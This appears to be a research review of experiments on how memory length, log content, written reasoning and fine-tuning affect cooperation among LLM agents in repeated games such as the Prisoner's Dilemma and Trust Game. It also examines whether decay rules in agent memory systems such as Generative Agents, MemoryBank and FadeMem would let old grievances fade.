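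Agents gained 1 point each for mutual cooperation and lost 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, it gained 2 and the other lost 2. All these amounts shrank with distance. An agent with no neighbours scored 0, so it was better off alone than in mutual defection. The program also reversed 3% of moves, adding noise that Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked.

Every prompt showed the neighbours' current moves. Prompts with memory also showed the agent's last one, two or three interactions with each neighbour. In the main runs, each agent also had a personality, given as five scores for traits such as agreeableness and neuroticism. A second set of runs left the personalities out.

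| Dealings remembered per neighbour | Cooperation, with personalities | Neighbours, with personalities | Cooperation, without | Neighbours, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 17.6 | 96.2% | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 3.8 | 83.4% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 2.7 | 75.0% | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 2.5 | 50.9% | 7.1 |

Agents with personalities but no memory gathered into one large cooperative cluster. When agents remembered one past interaction, clusters formed, defectors invaded them, the clusters collapsed, and the cycle repeated. When they remembered three, they scattered and defected. By the end, these agents were further apart than if they had been placed at random, which would have given each about 3.1 neighbours.

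Without personalities or memory, agents cooperated 96.2% of the time. Noise limits cooperation to 97%, so almost every agent must have intended to cooperate at almost every step. When agents without personalities could remember three past dealings, cooperation fell by nearly half. Personalities therefore made the decline much steeper but weren't its only cause. The comparison is a little uneven because each memory length had ten runs with personalities and three without.

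Hishiki and colleagues think that agents with defection-prone personalities spread distrust through the population. In the runs where agents remembered one past dealing, more agreeable agents cooperated more (a correlation of 0.55) and more neurotic ones less (−0.23). Models also differ in how much an assigned character changes their behaviour. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the aggressive strategies that Gemini 3.1 Pro generated still cooperated with each other 41% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those from GPT-5.4 Mini.

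Two features of the set-up probably made memory more harmful than it would be between two agents. The first is the number of neighbours. Suppose an agent has 17.6 neighbours, as in the cooperative cluster, and everyone intends to cooperate. With 3% noise, an agent that remembers one move per neighbour will remember at least one accidental defection about 41% of the time. If it remembers three moves per neighbour, this rises to about 80%, so a longer memory gives it more grievances even when every defection is accidental.

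Second, an agent makes one move for all its neighbours, so it can't defect against the one that wronged it and cooperate with the rest. If it retaliates against one neighbour, it also defects against every neighbour that cooperated, and each of them then has a defection in its log too.

Moving away can also preserve an agent's record of a neighbour's defection, because an old entry drops out only when the two have met again often enough to replace it. If the agent avoids a neighbour that defected by accident, the record never changes. Similarly, Görkem and Bingol's cooperators refused to play with good partners that had been unlucky once.

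Hishiki and colleagues offer a different explanation, that Gemini interprets a longer memory more negatively. Each agent explained its choice in one or two sentences, and the researchers used a separate language model to score the tone of the sentences that mentioned the past, from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The average fell from +0.60 with no memory to −0.24 with three remembered dealings. In the first 30 steps alone, the averages were +0.49 and −0.09. Because the gap appeared so early, the researchers attribute it to Gemini itself.

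The early drop doesn't establish that, because half the agents began by defecting, so a longer memory in the first steps contained more real defections to mention. Cooperation can also start to decline within thirty steps. A better test would give Gemini records of different lengths with the same proportion of defections and compare the tone of its replies.

The first version of the paper reported experiments with a second model, Gemma 3:4b. The revised version leaves them out until the researchers have validated them further, so for now the results apply only to Gemini 2.0 Flash.

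### Why agents without memory cooperated in one study and not the other

Cooperation was below 50% in most of Liu and colleagues' combinations when agents had no history, and close to zero in many. In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, agents cooperated more without memory than with any amount of it. Much of this contradiction arises because "no memory" means different things in the two studies.

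In Liu and colleagues' games, an agent with a window of zero is in much the same position as the students in Ma and colleagues' study who saw no history. Neither the agent nor its partner can reward cooperation or punish defection, so each round is in effect a separate game.

In Hishiki and colleagues' simulation, an agent with no memory can still see what its neighbours are doing now, so it can stay near those that cooperate and leave those that defect. This punishes defectors without any record of the past, because a defector that everyone avoids has nobody to exploit, and it gives agents that seek neighbours a reason to cooperate.

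Agents in Hishiki and colleagues' zero setting saw only current moves, so the information they had was closer to that in Liu and colleagues' one-round window. The two studies agree better when these settings are compared. Cooperation was at least 99% for all seven models in Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma with a one-round window, and at least 90%, to the nearest percent, in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation at the zero setting.

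Five of Liu and colleagues' models kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma however much history they saw, but Gemini agents cooperated less with each additional interaction they remembered, even without personalities. Noise may explain part of the difference in results, because it put defections into every agent's record. Differences between the models may explain the rest. We can't separate the two explanations without running both set-ups on the same model.

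### How far the results reach

Both sweeps used small or older models, so they are limited evidence about current agents. In Affonso's comparison of 25 more recent models, Anthropic's models all cooperated between 69% and 72% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. A result for one Gemini model may therefore not hold even for the next. Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, so they can't show how a log of 80 rounds would affect cooperation.

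Every group in the two sweeps also consisted of copies of one model, which probably exaggerates both good and bad outcomes. If a model tends to cooperate, its copy does too, so neither has to respond to a defection. Two copies of a model that tends to wait for the other side to resume cooperation can stay deadlocked. Agents from different firms would have different tendencies, and a single agent willing to cooperate first might end such a deadlock.

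Both studies compared windows of different lengths, and neither tested decay. It isn't obvious how to implement gradual decay for a language model, because its record is text, and a line of text can't be multiplied by 0.9 as a number can. A designer could make old entries less likely to appear in the prompt, summarize them, or label them as old without specifying how much weight the model should give them.

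## Is the harm done by the length of the log, its content or the reasoning about it?

The content of the log seems to cause most of the harm, and in some models written reasoning adds to it. There is little evidence that length is harmful by itself. Liu and colleagues' sweep couldn't separate these explanations, because an agent with a longer window gets a longer prompt, usually sees more defections, and has more to reason about before it moves. Researchers have since tried to change one of these factors at a time.

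| Experiment | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cooperation | the number of rounds shown | how many of those rounds are real |
| No written reasoning | the window and the rules of the game | whether the agent explains itself before moving |
| Fine-tuning | the window and the rules of the game | how the model reasons, and perhaps how readily it cooperates |
| Mixed windows | the game that the agents play together | how much of it each agent can see |
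| Cutting the log mid-game | the opponent, which always defects | what the log contains from round 14 |

### Replacing defections with invented cooperation

Liu and colleagues repeated the Trust Game with five models and always showed them 80 rounds, of which only the last X were real. They filled the older part of the log with invented rounds in which both players cooperated and earned 10 points each, a method they call memory sanitisation. The table compares the resulting cooperation rates, in percent, with those for ordinary windows with the same number of real rounds.

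| What the agent sees | Gemma | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 Scout | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 real rounds | 9.5 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 34.8 |
| 2 real rounds | 51.2 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 45.0 | 37.8 |
| 2 real, 78 invented | 84.0 | 36.3 | 97.4 | 87.9 | 45.4 |
| 10 real rounds | 31.8 | 8.6 | 32.8 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
| 10 real, 70 invented | 46.0 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| 40 real rounds | 11.8 | 3.7 | 8.3 | 3.6 | 38.3 |
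| 40 real, 40 invented | 10.6 | 13.5 | 31.6 | 11.6 | 28.5 |

All five models cooperated more when 78 of the log's 80 rounds were invented cooperation than when all 80 were real. They also cooperated more than they did with a log of only two real rounds, even though the 80-round log was 40 times as long. Both comparisons suggest that the harm comes from the log's content rather than its length.

Mistral is a partial exception. Adding invented cooperation to 10 or 40 real rounds lowered its cooperation by 7 to 10 points. A longer log may itself do some harm to a small model, or the model may be more inclined to cheat a partner with a good record, as Ma and colleagues' students sometimes were.

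Sanitisation records a partner's defection as cooperation, whereas a fading log would contain less and less about the defection over time. The ordinary two-round window is a fairer test of forgetting. For Gemma and the two Llama models, it produced only about half of the improvement, and the false entries produced the other half.

An agent with such a log would also be easy to exploit. Even if its partner defected in every round, 78 of the 80 entries (97.5%) would show cooperation, so an agent using the lenient 90% rule would cooperate forever. Liu and colleagues only paired copies of the same model, so they didn't measure this risk.

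In self-play, two agents that start with a record full of cooperation are less likely to defect, so each also faces fewer defections in the real rounds. The rates therefore measure how much a pair cooperates, not how a model would respond to a given number of defections.

A version in the Traveler's Dilemma, where players do best together by both claiming 5, gives cleaner evidence. It compared two conditions with logs of the same length and the same number of invented rounds. In one condition, every invented claim was a 5. In the other, the program drew invented claims from the mix that agents had actually made, then turned each 2 or 3 into a 2 and each 4 or 5 into a 5. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after the all-5 log and 3.1% after the mixed one. Mistral's rate fell from 52.4% to 28.8%. Gemma's barely changed (99.0% and 94.5%), and both Llama models cooperated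 almost always in either condition, as they already did with a real log. So low claims in a log of fixed length can greatly reduce cooperation, but only in some models.

### Moves without written reasoning

In the main sweep, agents wrote out their reasoning before each move. Liu and colleagues also ran every combination of model, game and window with agents instructed to give only their move. With an 80-round window in the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without written reasoning and 6.9% of the time with it.

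That is the largest difference they found. Their summary gives, for each model, the game in which reasoning did the most harm. The differences are generally smaller in the full results at 80 rounds. Cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17 of the 28 combinations, lower in 4, and the same in 7. On average it was about 10 points higher, but the median difference was less than 3 points, so a few very large gaps account for most of the average.

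Reasoning had the opposite effect on Gemma in the Public Goods Game, where the model contributed 53% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Llama-4-Scout-17B also did better with reasoning in the Traveler's Dilemma, at 100% with it and 67% without.

These comparisons show whether reasoning lowers cooperation, but not whether it makes a longer log more harmful. To test that, we can compare how much cooperation drops between a two-round and an 80-round window, with and without written reasoning. Averaged over all 28 combinations, it fell by 27 points with written reasoning and by 15 without it. Reasoning therefore seems to make a longer log more harmful, but much of the decline remains when agents don't write out their reasoning.

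The two GPT-OSS models account for most of the remaining harm. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 71.5 points in both versions. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's cooperation in the Trust Game fell from 90.6% to 1.6%. These models may still have been reasoning, though, because OpenAI built them to reason before giving a visible answer and they were only told not to explain.

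It would also be a mistake to read Llama's 100% as forgiveness. In the Trust Game without reasoning, it never cooperated when the prompt gave it a window of zero rounds. With an 80-round window it cooperated in every round, including the first, when the log was still empty. It can't have been responding to its partner's record at that point, and afterwards its partner never gave it a defection to forgive. (There is an odd exception at three rounds, where its cooperation dropped to 60.9% before returning to 100% at five. Several other models also have strange results at three rounds, so something may have differed in those runs.)

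The result fits a wider pattern. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) notes that recent studies have found that models with stronger reasoning abilities cooperate less in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Reasoning can lead a model to notice that defection has a higher payoff in a single round, whatever its log contains.

### What the agents wrote

The written reasoning might show why cooperation falls. Liu and colleagues counted suspicion words in it, such as "risk", "betray", "defect" and "punish", and cooperation words, such as "trust", "mutual", "fair" and "forgive". The table gives the number of each per 1,000 words of reasoning, averaged over all four games.

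| Model | Suspicion words, 2 rounds | Suspicion words, 80 rounds | Cooperation words, 2 rounds | Cooperation words, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.2 | 10.7 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 11.5 | 12.3 | 30.4 | 28.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 17.5 | 16.9 | 23.8 | 19.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 9.4 | 16.8 | 10.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14.4 | 12.9 | 35.6 | 15.3 |

With the longer window, the agents wrote less about what they could gain by working together. This cooperative language became rarer in every model, by 7% in Llama-4-Scout-17B and 57% in GPT-OSS-20B. Suspicious language hardly changed, which suggests that the agents didn't become more vengeful.

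A second count compared forward-looking terms, such as "future", "reputation" and "mutual benefit", with terms for risk and past patterns. With an 80-round window, forward-looking terms made up 50% of the terms counted in the combinations where cooperation stayed high and 34% where it fell. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that thinking about the future protects agents from the effects of a long log.

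The words may be a result of the agents' behaviour and not its cause. Two agents that have defected against each other for 80 rounds have little cooperation to write about. Late in a game, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning was sometimes only a copy of the last line of the log followed by a move, which would make cooperative words rarer even if the model's attitude had not changed.

The word lists are also crude. "Consistently" counts as a backward-looking word even when an agent writes that its partner has consistently cooperated, and "defect" counts as suspicious even when the agent is explaining why it won't defect.

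Hishiki and colleagues got a different result when they scored the tone of Gemini's explanations, which turned from positive to negative as memory grew. Both findings can be true, because an explanation can sound more negative just by losing its hopeful parts. But both teams scored explanations written after different histories, so neither result shows how agents would interpret the same log.

### Did fine-tuning teach forgiveness?

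To test whether forward-looking reasoning causes cooperation, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on pieces of reasoning that six models had written while playing the Public Goods Game. A language model scored 12,000 of these pieces for how forward-looking, coherent and specific they were. The researchers removed weaker examples and near-copies, then used 1,751 of the remaining 1,843 for training and the rest for checking.

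They then had copies of the tuned model play each other. With an 80-round window, cooperation rose in all four games:

| Game | Before | After | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 85.3% | 100.0% | 14.7 |
| Public Goods Game | 50.3% | 99.9% | 49.6 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 16.6% | 95.9% | 79.3 |
| Trust Game | 34.8% | 100.0% | 65.2 |

A long log no longer stops the tuned model from cooperating with its copy. It is unclear whether the training taught the model to think about the future or just to cooperate, because 98% of the forward-looking reasoning used as examples ended in cooperation, even though the examples weren't selected by their final move.

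The improvement in other games doesn't settle this. According to the appendix, the cooperative move is labeled A0 in three of the four games, so a model that had only learned to answer A0 would do well in those three. (The main text gives the Prisoner's Dilemma different labels.) In the Traveler's Dilemma, A0 is the lowest and least cooperative claim, so the model must have learned something more general than a label, but a general habit of cooperating would be enough to explain the improvement.

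A forgiving agent and an unconditional cooperator behave the same when their partner never defects. To tell which one the tuned model resembles, we'd need to see it play one partner that defects once and another that always defects. A forgiving agent should keep cooperating with the first but stop cooperating with the second. The appendix contains no such test. It does report tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming, to check that the tuning hadn't damaged the model's other abilities.

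The difference would matter a great deal in practice, because a constant defector can exploit an unconditional cooperator in every round.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, the researchers ran eight games at some window lengths, and in one or two of the eight the players undercut each other until cooperation collapsed. This suggests that the tuned model doesn't cooperate unconditionally in this game, because it can still respond to low claims with low claims. It also shows that the model doesn't always recover once a conflict starts.

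The experiment suggests that the effect of a long log on a model depends on the model's reasoning or disposition. A useful control would be to train a second copy of Mistral on equally cooperative examples that don't mention the future. If that copy did just as well, the forward-looking reasoning would have added nothing.

### Short and long memories in the same game

Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different memory windows in the Trust Game. One agent could see two rounds, and the other, a copy of the same model, could see 80. The agent with the shorter memory cooperated more with all five models, by 10 points for Mistral and 28 for Llama-4-Scout-17B.

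Part of that gap may come from the players' roles. The appendix lists the short-memory agent as player 1 and the long-memory agent as player 2 throughout, and only one role in the Trust Game offers 20 points for defecting against a cooperator.

The Public Goods Game gives a fairer comparison because it treats all players alike. When one short-memory agent played with two long-memory agents, it contributed more often than they did, by 33 percentage points for GPT-OSS-20B, 22 for Mistral and 5 for Gemma. With the two Llama models, the gap was less than a point. Seeing more of the same game therefore seems to make GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral agents less cooperative. The long-memory agents had both a longer log and more defections in it, so this test can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

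Was the short-memory agent exploited? The appendix gives contribution rates for these games but no payoffs. We can work out the payoffs from the rules of the Public Goods Game, because each player gets half a point for every point that anyone contributes and keeps whatever it doesn't contribute. If the three players contribute at rates c₁, c₂ and c₃, player 1 averages

0.5(c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + (1 − c₁)

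The last column of the table uses the contribution rates from games in which all three agents saw 80 rounds.

| Model | Short-memory agent | Each long-memory agent | Each agent if all three see 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.27 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.86 | 1.19 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 1.44 | 1.45 | 1.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

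With GPT-OSS-20B, the short-memory agent was clearly exploited. It averaged 0.86 points, less than the 1 point every player gets when nobody contributes. With Mistral it did better than that, but worse than its partners and worse than it would have done in a group of three long-memory agents. With Gemma it lost very little.

With Llama-4-Scout-17B, the short-memory agent's contributions may have helped everyone, since all three agents earned about 0.2 points more than in the group with only long memories. But contribution rates in that group varied so much between runs (mean 45.8%, standard deviation 24 points) that the difference could be due to chance.

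For the Trust Game, we can't tell who gained without knowing each agent's role and how often both cooperated in the same round. With Gemma's cooperation rates, for example, the short-memory agent would average between 4.7 and 6.1 points in the role with the larger temptation, and between 2.8 and 4.3 in the other. Constant mutual defection gives 4 points, so the agent could have done quite well or lost out by cooperating.

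### Cutting the log in the middle of a game

*Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the log during a game, using GPT-4o mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each game lasted 20 rounds. At round 14, counting from zero, the program removed the opponent's defections from the log, cut the log to the last three or the last seven rounds, or left it unchanged as a control.

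Overall, cooperation fell from 25.6% before round 14 to 20.1% afterwards. Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the record doesn't restore cooperation, because by then the agents have settled into defection.

The experiment can't settle that, because the opponent was a program that defected in every round. Even if an edit emptied the log, the next round added a new defection. The agents also had no reason to forgive, since going back to cooperation would only have lost them points.

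Cutting the log to three or seven rounds changed even less. The opponent defected in every round, so the shorter log had the same proportion of defections as the longer one. If anything, the small effect suggests that shortening a log does little good when the rounds that remain are all defections.

The control group is the more serious problem, because its cooperation fell by 5.36 points with an unedited log, compared with 5.06 points when the program removed defections. Half the agents had no access to the history, so editing it couldn't affect them. The table separates these agents from the others and gives the change in cooperation in percentage points.

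| Change to the log | All agents | Agents that saw the history | Agents that didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | −5.36 | −10.02 | −0.69 |
| Defections removed | −5.06 | −4.17 | −5.95 |
| Last 3 rounds kept | −4.37 | −7.04 | −1.69 |
| Last 7 rounds kept | −7.04 | −9.23 | −4.86 |

Among agents that saw the history, cooperation fell by nearly 6 points less when the program removed defections than when it changed nothing. This is only weak evidence that forgetting helped, because agents without a history also differed by up to 5 points between conditions, and those differences can only be chance.

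The overall fall is partly an effect of how the researchers divided the rounds. Almost all the agents that saw the history cooperated in the first round, before the opponent had done anything, and this raises their average for the period before the edit. Without that round, they cooperated in about 10.4% of moves before round 14 and 9.2% afterwards, so their behaviour hardly changed.

Some agents also had to write a reflection on the game each round, and these reflections stayed in the prompt after the edit. Cooperation fell by 8.26 points among agents that wrote reflections and by 2.65 among the rest. Monoli and colleagues suggest that agents will go on defecting if they keep reading their own arguments for it, even when the evidence is gone.

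That is plausible, and if true, deleting a record would do little good while the agent's notes still describe the offence. But the gap was nearly as large in the control group (7.84 points against 2.88), so we can't infer from it how reflections interact with forgetting. An experiment would have to delete the reflections from some agents' prompts and leave them in others'. It would also need an opponent that stops defecting at some point, so that returning to cooperation could benefit the agent.

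### The same games at different stages of training

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found the decline again, but it was smaller and depended on the model's training. The study compared three versions of each of seven small open models: a base version trained only to predict text, a second also trained on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a third trained further on people's preferences or on rewards.

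Copies of each version played seven games for 200 rounds with a window of either two or 40 rounds. The researchers averaged the results over the six games with two possible moves. With the longer window, cooperation fell by about 1 point in the base versions, 8 after supervised fine-tuning and 11 after the last stage. Five of the seven base versions cooperated more with the longer window, but every model cooperated less with it after each of the two later stages.

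For comparison, cooperation in the original sweep fell by an average of about 23 points between the same two windows, across all seven models and the three games with two moves. The models and most of the games differ, so we can't say which estimate is closer to what current agents would do.

Long prompts didn't harm the base versions, which suggests that length alone isn't the cause and that training changes how a model responds to its log. But the base versions may also have responded little to the game in general. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, they cooperated 53% to 54% of the time whether cooperation benefited the group greatly or only slightly. A model that chooses almost at random will neither punish a partner for past defections nor reward one for cooperating.

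*Coopshift* also includes tests in which different versions read the same past records. Their choices depended on whether the prompt described the current round as the last or left open the possibility of more. The same log can therefore lead to different moves depending on whether more rounds may follow, as Liu and colleagues' forward-looking explanation predicts.

Fixed records could also separate the three explanations more directly than any experiment so far. Researchers could write logs of 10, 40 and 80 rounds with the same proportion of defections and the same last few moves, then ask each model for one move, with and without written reasoning. Any difference in a model's moves between these logs would be due to length. Varying the proportion of defections at a fixed length would measure the effect of content, and comparing the moves made with and without written reasoning would show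 how much either effect depends on it.

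## Do the decay rules in agent memory systems let old grievances fade?

Old grievances probably don't fade if the agents keep dealing with each other. Most decay rules keep a memory longer when it seems important or when the agent uses it often, and a grievance against a regular partner is likely to meet both conditions. The designers mainly wanted agents to find useful facts and save storage, and there is little sign that anyone has tested whether their agents forgive.

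Two early designs from 2023, Generative Agents and MemoryBank, show how decay rules work. Both were built around models that are now several generations old, but newer systems still use many of the same ideas.

### A betrayal in Generative Agents

In *Generative Agents*, the program keeps all of a character's memories in one list and ranks them by recency, importance and relevance. The character forgets a memory only in the sense that others outrank it. Recency is 0.995^h, where h is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the memory, so it halves in about 138 hours, or nearly six game days. The language model rates importance from 1 to 10 only once, when the program stores the memory. The program rescales each of the three numbers to run from 0 to 1, then adds them.

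Suppose the model rates a betrayal 8 and a routine fair trade 2. (The paper rates neither, but it gives 8 for asking a crush out on a date and 2 for cleaning a room.) Suppose also that both are equally relevant, that recency counts from the event itself, and that the list is old and varied enough for the rescaling to use the full range. The betrayal's importance is then (8 − 1)/9, or 0.78, and the trade's is 0.11. The betrayal outranks a trade that has only just finished as long as

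0.995^h + 0.78 > 1 + 0.11

which holds for about 220 hours, or nine days.

The grudge can last longer than that, because the last fair trade is rarely recent when the agent has to decide. If A and B trade once a week, last week's trade has a recency of 0.43 by the time A makes its next move. That trade's total score is 0.54, so the betrayal, with an importance of 0.78, still scores higher even when its own recency has fallen to zero. The table shows how this depends on the rating.

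| Rating of the betrayal | Time it outranks a fresh fair trade | Gap between trades above which no fair trade ever outranks it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 hours | 300 hours |
| 6 | 117 hours | 162 hours |
| 8 | 219 hours | 81 hours |
| 10 | 438 hours | 23 hours |

The figures also depend on what else is in the list. If the oldest memory is only a week old, rescaling stretches small differences in recency, and the 220 hours shrink to about 95. If every rating in the list is between 2 and 8, rescaling puts the betrayal a full point ahead of the trade. Recency can make up at most one point, so the betrayal never falls behind.

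### Each meeting restarts the clock

So far the example has measured recency from the event, but the paper measures it from the memory's last retrieval. When A meets B, the program searches for memories of B, finds the betrayal near the top, adds it to the prompt and resets its recency. By the next meeting, the betrayal and the latest fair trade have decayed for the same length of time, so the betrayal leads by 0.67 points however long ago it happened. It can drop out of the prompt only if A stops meeting B, or if enough memories that are more relevant or more important take its place.

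This can make an agent harsher than a complete log would. Suppose the prompt has room for five memories of B, and B has failed once in a hundred trades. The program shows A the failure and four fair trades, so B appears to cooperate 80% of the time. Under the lenient rule, which requires 90%, A would never cooperate with B again. A five-week window would also show 80%, but only until the failure was more than five weeks old. With the complete log, A would see that B had cooperated 99% of the time and would keep trading.

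The program may also store the same grievance twice. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to 150, it prompts the model to draw conclusions and saves these "reflections" as new entries. A betrayal rated 8 counts as much towards that total as four fair trades. If the model concludes that B is unreliable, that conclusion gets its own rating and decays separately. *Remembering More, Risking More* points out that reflections don't replace the original observations.

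### Does fair dealing fade first?

The importance rating is based on how "poignant" a memory is, and the prompt's examples of a 10 are a break-up and a college acceptance. This design doesn't favor bad events over good ones, so a generous act could score as high as a betrayal.

Most fair dealing is routine, though, and the model rates one event at a time. Each fair trade gets a low score, and the formula doesn't add up the value of a hundred of them. The prompt also contains no history, so the score can't reflect whether a fair trade came from an honest partner or was a habitual cheat's first. People do seem to notice that difference, since Volstorf and colleagues found that they remember whichever type of partner is rarer. In this design, fair dealing would probably fade before offences do because of its low scores.

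That is a prediction from the prompt. An easy check would be to ask several models to rate matched descriptions of kept and broken agreements.

### MemoryBank: recall makes a memory stronger

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, designed a memory for a companion chatbot called SiliconFriend. They added forgetting mainly to make the chatbot seem more natural. The retention of a memory is

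R = e^(−t/S)

where t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it and S is its strength. S starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and sets t back to 0, so recalling a memory restarts its decay and also slows it from then on.

The table compares a grievance that never comes up again with one the agent recalls at every dealing. In both cases, one unit of time passes between dealings.

| Dealings since the offence | Retention if never recalled | Retention if recalled at every dealing |
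|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 61% |
| 3 | 5% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 82% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 90% |

If we read R as the chance that a memory survives, a grievance in the last column still has to survive every gap between dealings. Only about 5% would last through ten dealings, because so many disappear before the agent first recalls them. Grievances are therefore more likely to fade in MemoryBank than in Generative Agents. MemoryBank also has no importance rating to keep offences ahead of favours. But its formula doesn't specify the unit of time. If the agents deal ten times per unit instead of once, about 75% of grievances survive ten dealings.

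A grievance may persist even after the system loses the record of it. MemoryBank keeps a running description of each user's personality and includes it in the prompt, so the chatbot could forget a broken promise and still have a description of the user as unreliable.

Zhong and colleagues call their forgetting rule "exploratory and highly simplified". They tested the system on ten days of conversation with 15 users simulated by ChatGPT, and wrote 194 questions about the conversations. The chatbot retrieved the right memory for 71% to 86% of the questions, depending on the model and language. Scoring well on these questions depends on remembering, so the results can't show whether forgetting helped.

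### What newer systems forget, and why

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, sorts forgetting rules by whether they depend on a memory's age, how often the agent retrieves it, or how important it seems. A rule based only on age treats offences and favours alike. The other two kinds can keep a grievance from fading if the agent retrieves it often or rates it important, and several recent systems combine them.

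*SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) uses the same retention formula as MemoryBank, but a memory's strength S depends on how often the agent has used it, its importance, how often other information has confirmed it, and its "emotional salience". A betrayal by a regular partner could score highly on all four. The program classes a memory as forgotten when retention falls to 5%, which takes about 3S units of time, so doubling a memory's strength doubles the time until it is forgotten. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible curve, which can drop quickly at first or stay level for a while, but it also measures time from the last successful retrieval. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of city travel, adds recency and importance together much as Generative Agents does.

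Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *FadeMem*, describe one of these systems in more detail. Each memory has an importance score I, which rises when it is relevant to recent events, recent itself, or often used. After t days its strength is

v(t) = v(0) · exp(−λt^β), with λ = 0.1 · exp(−μI)

where μ sets how much importance slows the decay. Important memories go into a long-term layer with β = 0.8, and unimportant ones into a short-term layer with β = 1.2. At zero importance, the half-lives are about 11 and 5 days. A memory needs an importance of 0.7 to enter the long-term layer, so half-lives there should in practice be longer than 11 days. Using a memory also restores part of its strength.

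FadeMem's handling of repeated events could count against a partner who usually trades fairly. When a new memory resembles an older one and is compatible with it, the program lowers the older one's importance in proportion to the resemblance. It can also merge similar memories from around the same time into one entry that fades more slowly. Twenty fair trades might become a single lasting entry, while one failed trade stays separate. An agent that counted entries would then find one good and one bad. An agent that used a language model to read them might judge better, provided the merged text still mentioned all twenty trades.

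When two memories contradict each other, the program weakens the older one. This comes close to forgiveness if "B delivers on time" replaces "B doesn't deliver". But a failure in week 20 and a delivery in week 21 both happened, so the program could reasonably treat them as compatible and leave the grievance mostly intact.

Wei and colleagues wanted to reduce storage and clutter without losing useful facts. In 30 days of simulated interactions, FadeMem retained 82.1% of critical facts, such as users' preferences, while using 55% of the storage. A competing system, Mem0, retained 78.4% and used 100%. Other tests measured retrieval and reasoning over long conversations, and how well the system resolved 4,075 conflicts that the researchers had planted between memories.

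Alqithami (2025) was more concerned with privacy in *Forgetful but Faithful*, which compared six forgetting policies, including dropping the oldest memories, the least recently used, or random ones. Across 300 simulation runs, a hybrid policy did best on a combined score for coherent behaviour, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. An agent that forgot who had cheated it would presumably lose points for social recall.

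Other recent designs have similar aims. The design in *Selective Forgetting* (2026) stores memories as a network and removes parts that are out of date or of little use. *FSFM* (2026) presents forgetting as a way to improve efficiency, memory quality and security. A program that selects memories by usefulness could well keep a grievance even if it is out of date.

None of the tests described here measured cooperation after a defection, and no published test of a decay-based agent memory appears to have done so. The closest experiments, by Liu and colleagues and by Hishiki and colleagues, changed how many past rounds or dealings agents could see. A direct test would have two agents play a long game with one accidental defection, and compare how cooperation recovers with no decay, with decay from the time of the event, and with decay from the last retrieval.

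### Learning agents that overlook bad outcomes

Some learning agents are designed to ignore bad outcomes. They use versions of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run reward from each action in each situation. After acting, it subtracts that estimate from the sum of the reward it received and the estimated value of what comes next. Ordinary Q-learning then adds αδ to the estimate, where δ is the difference and α is the learning rate.

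This can go wrong when two agents learn to work together. A good joint plan looks bad while the partner is still trying actions at random, so both agents may settle for something safer and worse. Two changes to the update rule help to prevent this:

- Hysteretic Q-learning uses the rate α when an outcome is better than expected and a smaller rate β when it is worse.
- Lenient Q-learning always learns from good surprises but ignores a bad one with probability 1 − e^(−KT). K is a constant, and T is a "temperature" that starts high and falls each time the agent tries that action in that situation.

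For example, if KT starts at 3 and falls by 1% per try, the agent ignores 95% of bad surprises at first, 67% after 100 tries, 14% after 300, and 2% after 500. This is roughly the reverse of a fading grievance, since the agent is most tolerant at the start and becomes stricter with experience.

In *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Palmer, Tuyls and colleagues compared hysteretic and lenient agents in a task where agents had to cooperate to transport objects. Hysteretic agents did well when rewards were predictable, but lenient agents were more likely to find the best joint plan when rewards were partly random.

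Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, purely by chance. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, a hysteretic agent's estimate settles around 9.1, although the average reward is only 5. The agent would wrongly prefer this action to one that always gives 7. A lenient agent also starts out too optimistic, but its estimate approaches the true average as its leniency runs out. However, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a lenient agent has to store and update a temperature for every history and action.

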